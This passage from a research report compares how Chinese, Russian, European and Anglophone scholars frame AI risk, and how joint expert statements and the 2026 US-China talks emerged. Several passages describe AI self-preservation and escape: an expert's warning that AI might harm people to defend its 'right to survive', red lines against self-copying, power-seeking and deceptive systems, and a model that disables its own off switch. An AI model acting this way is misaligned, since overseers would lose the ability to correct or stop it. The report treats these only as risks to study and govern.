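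Sanctions especially affect technical research. Immediately after the invasion, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a leading technical university near Moscow. The US sanctioned Skoltech that August. Russia imposes restrictions too. Pantserev's article carries a footnote stating that Russia has declared Stanford University "undesirable", although he mentions Stanford only for a method of representing words as numbers. Russians who take part in an "undesirable" organisation's activities risk fines and, for repeated offences, prison. Two years before Pantserev's article, Eresko cited Stanford's AI Index without such a warning.

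Military research is also hard to survey. Pomozova and Litvak refer to studies that rate Russian specialists highly, particularly in military projects, but researchers can't publish much of that work. The open literature may therefore understate how much Russian engineers worry about losing control of weapons.

Nobody knows how many AI researchers have left Russia. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe searched public researcher profiles and found that at least 2,500 scholars in all fields had moved abroad by early 2024. The true number is probably higher, because many people never update their profiles. The digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022, but most of them were not academics.

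Russian scholarship can also look more uniform than Russian scholars are, because critics of the state who emigrate no longer count as part of it and those who stay may avoid sensitive subjects. To separate the two effects, a researcher could follow authors from 2019 onwards and compare those who left with those who remained. Emigrants who began to criticise the state only after leaving had probably kept quiet out of caution. If they had criticised it all along, their departure helped change the Russian literature.

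## Testing the explanations for the differences

Scholars offer six main explanations for why research communities take different AI risks seriously: political systems, the technology race, researchers' disciplines, funding, cultural tradition, and language. No study yet separates these causes statistically. Comparing the four communities as wholes can't separate them either, because there are more explanations than communities, and China differs from Europe in all six ways. Narrower comparisons are more informative, such as those between two authoritarian states or between engineers and lawyers in one country.

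### Political system and censorship

A government can shape research by punishing criticism and rewarding work on its own priorities. If this were the main cause of the national differences, scholars in authoritarian states would avoid discussing their own government's uses of AI, and the risks they chose to study would closely match those listed in official texts.

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviewed 262 articles from leading Chinese social science journals, most of them published in 2020. Fewer than half cited real AI scandals. The articles mentioned Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times, and ByteDance, the most-cited Chinese company, 8 times. The scholars wrote very little about government facial recognition or social credit, a set of official and commercial schemes for blacklisting or rating people and companies. They discussed AI surveillance as a matter of privacy,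 and few used the word "freedom".

Zhu suggests that scholars may have avoided controversy or journals may have filtered out criticism, but could not establish which. The company figures are weaker evidence than they look, because European articles might cite Google and Facebook just as often. The near-silence about state surveillance is harder to explain without political pressure.

The choice of risks followed official priorities less closely. Privacy came first, with 99 articles, followed by inequality (95) and threats to human agency (88), while security had 50. The government was drafting a personal data law at the time, so privacy was also a safe subject. But other evidence also suggests that the state does not set the whole agenda. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, concludes that companies, academics and the public help shape the country's AI ethics debate. *Online public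 discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) found a broad range of concerns on two social media platforms.

The division between democracies and authoritarian states does not fully explain these differences. The Chinese and Russian governments both restrict criticism, yet Chinese institutions test models for deception and dangerous knowledge, while Russia's 2026 AI law concentrates on who built a model and where it processes data. Democracies also differ from one another. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40% of young people in both the US and India consider the dangers of AI very serious, compared with about 13% in China, which is close to the figures for Italy and Japan. These respondents are members of the public, not researchers, but their answers do not follow a simple division between democracies and authoritarian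 states.

### Position in the technology race

A country that depends on foreign AI has reason to fear losing access to it. If dependence causes concern about sovereignty, that concern should appear in democratic Europe as well as in Russia and China.

Europe shares the concern with technological sovereignty. In *Competition of Regulatory Paradigms in the Field of AI*, Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026) counted keywords in official documents and found one mention of technological or digital sovereignty in the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and ten in two EU plans from 2025. Mentions of "ethical" fell from 91 in the EU's 2019 guidelines to seven in the 2025 plans.

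These counts exaggerate the change. A set of ethics guidelines will use "ethical" more than an industrial plan, and the researchers did not adjust for document length. They also searched for "human rights" and found no mentions in the proposed AI Act, but EU law usually uses the term "fundamental rights". Still, the EU's later sovereignty package and European scholars' work on dependence suggest the same change.

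Ramich and her colleagues conclude that the US, the EU and China all move towards sovereignty as geopolitical tension rises. The US leads the AI race, so dependence can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why Russian writers extend sovereignty to values and information while most Europeans concentrate on suppliers.

Researchers may start to worry about loss of control once their own country builds powerful models. If so, Chinese interest should have risen as Chinese models improved. It did, as shown by the number of frontier safety papers and the successive national frameworks. Geopolitechs attributes the 2025 framework partly to rapid technical progress, including AI agents and small open models that more people could use.

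But American models improved over the same period, and Chinese reports on loss of control took most of their examples from those models. Chinese researchers may therefore be responding to AI progress anywhere. A comparison with Europe, whose models lag behind, could help. In *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a University of Helsinki master's thesis, Jiang (2025) found that EU papers discussed uncontrollable AI less in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019. This would fit the theory, but the earlier period contains only 23 EU papers.

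AI capability also does not explain where the concern began. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines beyond human control two decades ago, and in Russia, Turchin took up human extinction long before the country had a competitive language model. Capability more plausibly explains why the concern spread from a few writers to laboratories and standards bodies.

### Discipline or nation

Lawyers look for violations of rights, while engineers look for faults in systems. If discipline influences which AI risks academics take seriously more than country does, engineers in different countries should agree with one another more than with the lawyers at their own universities.

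Jiang's thesis comes closest to a direct test. It covers 844 AI ethics papers by scholars in China and 598 by scholars in the EU, all published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang divided the papers into science and social science, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each one and record whether it discussed each topic on a list.

Privacy and human autonomy were common concerns in both regions. Chinese papers discussed security and uncontrollability more often, while EU papers gave more attention to transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Within each region, scientists and social scientists raised similar problems. They differed more in the remedies they proposed, with scientists in both regions favouring technical solutions. On its face, the thesis suggests that region matters more than discipline in determining which risks researchers raise.

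The separate results for each discipline are essential because social scientists wrote 84% of the Chinese papers but only 45% of the EU ones. If 40% of social scientists and 20% of scientists in both regions discussed uncontrollable AI, the overall shares would be about 37% in China and 29% in the EU, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the mix of authors. Jiang still found regional differences after separating the disciplines, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

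Three features of the method could produce false regional differences, however:

- **Language and database:** All the Chinese papers came from CNKI, and all the EU papers were in English and came from Web of Science. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of region from that of language or journal.
- **Translation:** For "security", the Chinese list used *anquanxing* (安全性), which also covers safety. A Chinese paper on accidents could count as a paper on security, while a similar English one might not.
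- **Correction of errors:** Jiang checked the model against 78 hand-labelled papers, or about ten for each combination of region, discipline and period. If the model was right less than half the time on a topic in one of these groups, the correction changed every "yes" in that group to "no". Otherwise it left every answer as it was. A handful of papers could therefore remove a topic from hundreds of others.

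Outside AI ethics, discipline seems to matter more. Only seven of the 262 articles in Zhu's review had an author from the natural sciences or engineering, partly because Zhu searched only a social science index. The leading topic in the 262 articles was privacy, while in Concordia AI's count of technical papers from China it was alignment. Two groups of scholars in the same country, some at the same universities, thus produced very different lists of risks.

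Some engineers also resemble their foreign colleagues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for many of the same dangers as American and British evaluators, and AIRI's researchers in Moscow study how a language model's safeguards fail. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the resemblance is.

The evidence is consistent with the idea that discipline largely determines which field people enter, while region influences what they emphasise within it. A Chinese engineer is more likely than a Chinese lawyer to study alignment, but if the engineer writes about ethics instead, the article's emphasis may be closer to the lawyer's.

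### Who pays

Funders can create posts, conferences and training programmes for the risks they care about. If money is the main cause of the national differences, research on a risk should grow where funding arrives and shrink where it stops.

Philanthropic donations helped to build the Anglophone institutions that work on existential risk. The phrase "responsible research and innovation" almost disappeared from EU research law after the European Commission's programme dedicated to it ended. In both cases, funding affected how visible an idea was.

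It is less clear that funding changes what most researchers believe. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about existential risk, and that it was not among the top ten concerns. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also studies loss of control, so such work doesn't require philanthropy.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because donors choose topics that already worry them and researchers apply to donors who share their interests. A better test would follow researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups later worked on the same risks, the money probably had little effect on which risks they studied.

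### Philosophical and cultural tradition

People from different traditions may start from different ideas of a good society and so see different things as harm. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina make this argument in full, starting with Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), which its supporters often present as a neutral procedure. They argue that RRI assumes autonomous individuals, democratic participation, and decisions that gain authority from scientific reasoning and consensus. As they describe it, RRI holds that nobody knows in advance what the common good is, so citizens, experts and politicians have to work it out through public debate.

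According to Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, Chinese AI ethics starts from harmony (*he*, 和), a proper social order that virtuous leaders maintain, and gives scholars a special role. In imperial China, Confucian scholars known as the literati served the state and gave rulers moral guidance. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina describe today's AI experts as "digital literati", who speak for the people through committees and official papers in place of open public participation.

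They associate Russian thought with the values of the collective good, national culture and technological sovereignty. They draw on a Russian philosophical tradition that treats technology as an expression of culture and goes back to the engineer Peter Engelmeyer in the late 19th century.

In the hospital hiring example, a European ethicist would ask whether job applicants had a say in the system's design. A Chinese ethicist might ask whether responsible experts had guided the design and whether the system supported social trust. A Russian ethicist might ask whether the system served the community and stayed under national control.

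Mikhailovsky and Seredkina therefore propose a "multipolar architecture of responsibility", in which countries agree on a minimum set of principles, find ways to translate one another's values, and otherwise govern AI through their own institutions.

*Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (Fung, 2021) also uses culture to explain the differences between the two regions. Jiang summarises a later article in which Fung and a co-author argue that Chinese guidelines assume mutual trust and encourage good conduct, while European ones assume that power needs oversight and rely more on prohibitions.

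#### Does culture explain too much?

Such accounts can hide disagreement within a country. Zhu found that Chinese scholars who write about advanced AI divide into two camps. One holds that humans must always come first. The other argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism place people less firmly at the centre of the world, and so make it easier to accept AI as a moral agent.

Cultural accounts can also make a government's position look like an ancient tradition. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways of doing this: claiming that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Similar complaints predate the AI debate. In a discussion of human rights in East Asia published by the Carnegie Council (1996), a critic objected to a "convenient selection of modernity" that merely pleases "power elites".

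Some of the evidence that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina offer is open to this objection. They cite an AI training dataset of Chinese values in which harmony is central. But harmony is also one of the government's twelve official "core socialist values", which Chinese chatbots must reflect by law, so its presence in a model may owe more to regulation than to Confucian tradition.

For Russia, the three values are partly a proposal. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina suggest using them to enrich the AI Ethics Code, because they find its passages on culture largely declarative. They also credit much of the idea of "sovereign AI" to Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company NVIDIA, which sells the hardware such projects need.

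Mikhailovsky and Seredkina do recognise that national models can be self-serving. They criticise a Beijing research group's classification, which rated China high on both central control and collaboration, but Russia low on collaboration. They lower China's rating because companies there need to follow the party line to take part in major projects. They raise Russia's, largely because companies, officials and academics wrote the ethics code together, so each team rates its own country more favourably than the other team does.

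More broadly, they reply that supposedly universal principles also come from a particular tradition. They cite a review of more than 60 AI strategies and programmes, in which nearly 80% mentioned diversity and inclusion but only about 20% included concrete measures. They also warn that public consultation can merely legitimise decisions already made. This criticism of European claims to neutrality is fair, but the liberal origins of one set of principles do not show that harmony or sovereignty guides what Chinese or Russian scholars study.

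Cultural explanations can also fit almost any result. Jiang uses Confucian ideas of stability to explain why Chinese papers emphasise security, and the related goal of a harmonious society to explain their growing interest in privacy and fairness. Jiang also attributes Chinese scholars' preference for legislation to trust in virtuous government, but a simpler explanation is that the EU had already proposed a comprehensive AI law while China lacked one.

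Surveys of the public give only limited support to culture as an explanation. Brauner and colleagues describe a 20-country study that measured national culture, but the main explanations for people's views of AI were age, gender and education. They also cite a comparison in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans did, but the researchers could not confirm a difference in fear. In GlobeScan's results, young Indians and Indonesians worry roughly as much as young Americans, which does not fit a division between a fearful West and a trusting East.

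### Language and misunderstanding

Separate publishing systems could cause differences if scholars mainly respond to work in their own language. But as the computer scientist Andrew Ng has pointed out, Chinese researchers usually know English, while few English-speaking researchers can read Chinese.

Zhu's data fit this pattern. Of the 110 Chinese articles that cited ethical guidelines, more than half cited European ones, and only 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. The EU's data protection law appeared in 43. Language therefore seems to limit foreigners' access to Chinese work more than it limits Chinese scholars' access to foreign ideas. Even researchers who share a language may not engage with each other's work, since most English-language papers on AI safety or ethics ignore the other field.

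ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), from Cambridge and Chinese research institutions, build a broader argument on this asymmetry in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between Europe, North America and East Asia.

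Privacy is one of their main examples. Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for data privacy breaches in November 2019, yet Western writers often assumed that China cared little about privacy. Chinese observers tended to treat the US as typical of the West and miss Europe's stricter rules. Many Western accounts also described social credit, a patchwork of separate systems, as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. Widely quoted American figures for China's public spending on AI research may also have been wrong by a factor of ten.

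ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain, especially about the relationship between individuals, society and the state. But they argue that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons, which philosophers call an "overlapping consensus". For example, a Buddhist and a Western liberal might both support human rights but disagree about humanity's place in the universe. Critics reply that such agreements may be too vague or fragile to be worth much. The group answers that a rule is more robust when several traditions independently justify it.

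Their evidence consists of examples, earlier research and a 2019 workshop. None of this evidence measures how many disputes come from misunderstanding, so their central claim is hard to test directly.

#### What happened after 2020

Later evidence supports much of what they wrote about scholars. Zhu found privacy at the top of the Chinese list, and in 2021 China passed a personal data law that resembles the EU's. Scientific contacts also continued. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) records that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng Yi, his co-author on the paper, held their third annual workshop in December 2022. They later led the 2025 expert report on risks to human survival. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War.

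Negotiations over UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics show the promise and limits of their argument. Zhu writes that Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between people and AI as a core value. Some representatives would not accept "harmony" or "a community with a shared future for mankind", which is also a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. The final text referred instead to "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", but kept the idea that AI should not threaten the coexistence of people, other living beings and nature. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation. The delegates were able to agree on much of the content once they removed language with political associations.

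ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' argument has held up less well for trust between states than for what scholars care about. The US has restricted China's access to advanced chips. Both sides understand what the restrictions are for, and better translation can't remove their conflicting interests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged political tension and the power of large states, but left a full analysis of them to others. They also did not cover Russia, whose break with Western institutions after 2022 followed its invasion of Ukraine.

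### Weighing the explanations

To separate these causes, a study would need papers by engineers and social scientists from all four communities, in both English and their national languages. It would also need to compare what the same researchers wrote before and after a sudden change, such as the American chip restrictions of 2022. If Chinese engineers and lawyers both began to write more about sovereignty soon afterwards, while their European colleagues did not, dependence would be a more likely cause than discipline or ancient tradition.

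Until such a study exists, the last column of the table can only give rough judgements. The explanations overlap, so their contributions don't add up to a whole.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Worst counterexample | What it plausibly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political system and censorship | Chinese articles say little about state surveillance | China and Russia both restrict criticism but treat loss of control differently | Much of what scholars leave out, less of what they choose to study |
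| Dependence on foreign technology | Democratic Europe also worries about sovereignty | The US is moving the same way while leading the race | Much of the concern about suppliers, little of the Russian concern about values |
| AI capability | Chinese work on loss of control grew as models improved | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Turchin wrote about the danger long before | Much of the recent growth, little of the origin |
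| Discipline | Chinese social scientists and engineers study different risks | Both disciplines raise similar problems within each region in Jiang's data | Probably the largest share of the gaps between whole literatures |
| Funding | Donors built Anglophone institutions for work on existential risk | A state-backed Chinese laboratory studies loss of control too | Much of the visibility of existential risk, little elsewhere |
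| Cultural tradition | Chinese scholars promote harmony in international texts | Chinese scholars disagree about whether people must come first | Some of the vocabulary and justifications, probably little of the choice of risks |
| Language and publishing | English-speaking readers miss much Chinese work | Anglophone safety and ethics researchers ignore one another | Much of the apparent difference, a small part of the real one |

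## How scientists from different countries agree on shared priorities

Scientists from different countries usually reach a joint statement on AI risks in five steps. First, organisers choose the participants. The participants then list risks, look for those that several research communities accept, agree on wording that everyone can sign, and turn the result into research tasks. Each step leaves something out, so the final statement may poorly reflect what the signatories' colleagues at home think.

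### Looking for common ground in public statements

Before a meeting, organisers can compare experts' public statements. Wasil and Durgin did this for the US and China in 2024. For China, they used a chain of search terms to find statements by officials and by leading institutions that advise the government. For the US, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress. They say the search was neither systematic nor comprehensive.

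Experts in both China and the United States feared AI that escapes human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet filtering system, warned that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told US senators that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes. Congressman Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention.

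Content security appeared only on the Chinese side. Under one standard in the collection, companies are to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Chinese officials also asked for equal access to AI and supported talks on a UN institution to govern it. An American bill, by contrast, proposed common standards among like-minded countries.

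The quoted Chinese statements on safety come mostly from scientists and a standards committee, while the American ones come from politicians, a company head and Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. Readers can therefore learn little about American academics from the comparison.

Selected quotations also can't show how common a view is. Suppose 10,000 Chinese experts have commented on advanced AI. A collector looking for experts who fear extinction would have 200 to choose from if 2% held that view and 6,000 if 60% did. A paper with room for seven quotations could look the same in both cases. To estimate the share, the collector would need a random sample that included experts who dismiss the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a newer collection of official quotations, has the same limitation, as its title suggests.

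Wasil and Durgin also include eight quotations from joint statements by experts and governments. Five come from a single series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi, whom the paper quotes separately as Chinese voices, both signed IDAIS statements, so the collection counts some people twice.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Zhang, Andrew Yao and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started IDAIS in October 2023. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings.

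| Meeting | Main subject of the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Research and international coordination to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that AI development must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good"; plans for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

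The Beijing participants named red lines for AI. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they wanted to ban systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories call the list non-exhaustive and promise to extend it. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they proposed in Venice that developers prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines.

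The Shanghai statement had 32 signatories. About half worked in China, including Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two staff members of CAICT. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and a researcher from Anthropic also signed. The only signatory with a listed affiliation in continental Europe was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, and none listed a Russian institution. The Venice signatories had included the chair of the committee that drafts European AI standards.

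The Shanghai signatories asked developers to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. They asked countries to agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also asked researchers to work on AI that is safe by design, instead of adding safeguards later. IDAIS's summary of the statement does not name particular red lines, so the Beijing list is still more concrete.

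Concordia AI notes that earlier statements had mostly described future risks. But the signatories in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' control and tended to do so.

The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, who is a member of the Politburo, and a vice-minister of science. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings do not specify which risks they discussed. The scientists had access to powerful people, but these accounts do not show that they changed any policy.

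Two months later, a much larger group published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 70 organisations joined the call, which The Verge quotes as demanding a political agreement by the end of 2026. Its list of dangers also includes disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. A longer list makes it easier for more groups to join but gives governments less guidance on what to tackle first.

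### The Singapore research agendas

The Singapore government has hosted two meetings to turn broad agreement into technical research tasks. The meetings produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
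| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Chinese contributors | Universities, research institutes and Concordia AI | Also CAICT and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei |
| Russian institutions | None | None |
| Main research areas | Assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems after release | The same, plus helping society withstand failures and misuse |
| Special subject | None | Managing the risks of AI agents |
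| Outside the scope | Research on AI policy | Research on AI policy |

Neither document names the countries. In both years, the contributors included people affiliated with institutions in Singapore, the US, the UK, Canada, China, France, Japan and South Korea. Officials from the EU's AI Office and the British AI institute took part both times, and an official from India's IT ministry joined in 2026. No US federal agency appears on either year's list of contributors. All contributors took part as individuals, so an official's participation does not commit their government.

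In 2025, a committee of eight experts drafted the text from existing research agendas and revised it after participants commented. Most of those agendas, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, came from English-speaking countries. The committee also used the English-only MIT AI Risk Repository. A concern missing from these sources could enter the text only if a participant raised it during the consultation.

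The 2026 document groups its tasks into seven policy areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and sexual images
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models with open weights
- loss of control and oversight of AI development

Privacy, discrimination, content security and sovereignty do not have their own areas, though privacy appears in a list of effects that researchers should measure when people use AI in real life.

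The Grok images show that turning a shared concern into a research task can leave out part of the concern. The Irish regulator treated them as a data protection issue, and Xin and Wang as a content safety problem. In Singapore, the tasks became removing a model's ability to undress people and making safeguards survive retraining. Engineers in any country can work on these tasks without settling the legal question of consent. But Casper and Mindermann also write that the science in this area is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A technical research agenda can only partly address that problem.

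Some technical work is also easier to share than the rest. Tegmark and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about aviation safety. A company or country could gain by warning others that a new model helps criminals, but it might not want to share a method for drawing even more dangerous abilities out of a model, because others could use the method to do harm.

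### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and recommends no policies. More than 30 people write it under Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for the text. Specialists comment on early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society organisations then review the combined draft. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so a government cannot veto a sentence the way it often can in a diplomatic negotiation.

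Bengio and colleagues list panel members from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN in the 2026 edition. The countries include China and Ukraine, but not Russia or the US. Chinese participation was narrower than the list suggests. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, but only one member of the writing group came from an organisation based in China, and none of the named companies and civil society groups that reviewed the draft were from China. No Russian institutions appear in any of these groups.

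The table compares some main concerns of the four communities with the risk sections of the 2026 edition. Page counts are approximate and measure attention, not quality.

| Concern | Where it is prominent | Coverage in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Anglophone safety research, Chinese technical research | Own section, 8 pages |
| Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Anglophone safety research, Chinese technical research | Two sections, 14 pages |
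| Privacy and discrimination | European law, Anglophone ethics research | No section |
| Content security | Chinese regulation and policy writing | No section |
| Hostile influence on public opinion | Russian research on psychological security | Section on influence and manipulation, 7 pages |
| Technological sovereignty | Russian and some European and Chinese research | No section |

The report does not cover privacy or sovereignty in depth. The team dropped privacy when it narrowed the scope after 2025, leaving such concerns to other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel. Sovereignty fits poorly because the report focuses on what highly capable AI systems can do, not on which country owns them, although an Indian minister's foreword does raise fair access to computing power and data. Experts from dozens of countries reviewed the report, but a balanced view of the four communities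 still requires other sources on both subjects.

### When signatories mean different things by "control"

Nearly everyone could sign a joint statement that says "Advanced AI must remain under human control." Chinese officials already use similar language. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) mentions "controllability" alongside safety, reliability and fairness, and the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) says that AI should always remain under human control. But signatories could understand the sentence differently. A safety researcher would read it as a promise to prevent loss of control, which Tegmark and colleagues define as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", while a European lawyer would think of the human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

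The signatories might disagree once someone asked whether a particular system complied. The table applies three common interpretations to the hospital's hiring system.

| What happens at the hospital | Engineer looking for loss of control | Lawyer checking human oversight | Official checking independence from foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every ranking without reading it | No violation | Violation | No violation |
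| A foreign supplier can withdraw the model at any time | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| The model disables its own off switch | Violation | Violation | Probably a violation |

In practice, interpretations overlap more than this. Tegmark and colleagues' definition also covers people who passively give up control, so some engineers would worry about careless approval if it spread through the whole economy. Still, the model that disables its off switch is the best starting point for joint research, because all three people want to know how often models do this. Casper and Mindermann make a similar distinction for AI agents by treating "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles.

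People who fear the same event can also expect different remedies. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of unstoppable AI with how Beijing might respond, by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. This response depends on the state's power over people and networks, so it would do little against a model that had already copied itself to servers in other countries.

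An agreed text can differ between languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The English text defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on behalf of a government would arguably count under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

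The two versions also describe the stakes differently. The English version mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese version mentions hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This may be a translation error, but anyone who quotes the statement should check both versions.

The choice of subject probably made the London statement easier to sign. The scientists warned that non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to defend such attackers. But the statement's priorities do not include limits on governments' own use of AI for cyberattacks. The scientists also left out the word "existential", which appeared in the Beijing statement,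 and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger.

### Do these groups gather people who already agree?

The participant lists support the criticism that organisers tend to invite people who already agree. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee had also signed one. All four IDAIS founders advised on or led the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and sat on that year's Singapore steering committee. The report also lists Zeng Yi as an author. The three projects are therefore not independent evidence of a worldwide consensus.

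The Chinese signatories may not be typical of their colleagues either. Several are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which internationally represents the country's more concerned experts. The Straits Times reports that many people in China see warnings of an AI apocalypse as remote and distinctly Western.

The top priority can depend on who takes part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes more than 1,500 written submissions made before a 2026 international dialogue on AI governance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists and officials meeting separately could therefore choose different global priorities from the same list.

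The participants do not agree about everything. Tegmark and colleagues acknowledge that some experts consider loss of control in the next few years implausible, while others think it likely. Both groups can support better tests, since the results could prove either of them wrong. Participation has also widened. The CAICT staff who signed in Shanghai were new to IDAIS, and Chinese AI companies joined the Singapore process a year later.

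Defenders of these meetings can also reply that shared technical work does not need members who represent every academic community. If a laboratory in Shanghai and one in London develop a test for whether models resist being switched off, other researchers can repeat it and look for mistakes. The test's value does not depend on how many Chinese or British academics fear extinction. Russian engineers could use it too, although no Russian institution helped choose the priorities.

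This reply is convincing for individual tests but not for the choice of what to study. Casper and Mindermann hope their document will inform research funding. The choice between funding work on loss of control and work on discrimination depends partly on values, and a small group of like-minded experts cannot settle it for everyone else. Organisers could reduce the problem by inviting sceptics and publishing rejected proposals. They could also ask signatories to apply the main terms to a few concrete cases before signing, to reveal disagreements before a joint project begins.

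## What the differences mean for agreements between governments

Governments that frame AI risk differently can still reach agreements on it, mainly when an agreement restrains someone else or commits the governments to something they already planned to do. The 2026 talks between the United States and China fit this pattern. They produced statements about criminals, terrorists and human control, and a plan for reporting AI incidents, but no public limit on the AI that either country builds.

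### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not resume until 2026.

A new American model helped to revive the talks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. On this account, Beijing came to the talks out of concern for its networks, and neither side had to adopt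 the other's view of AI risk.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and China's leader agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups.

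The first session took place in September, as part of trade consultations in the US. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The two governments were therefore discussing AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs.

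Later that week, Xi visited Washington. Both governments then announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another AI dialogue, to be held in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

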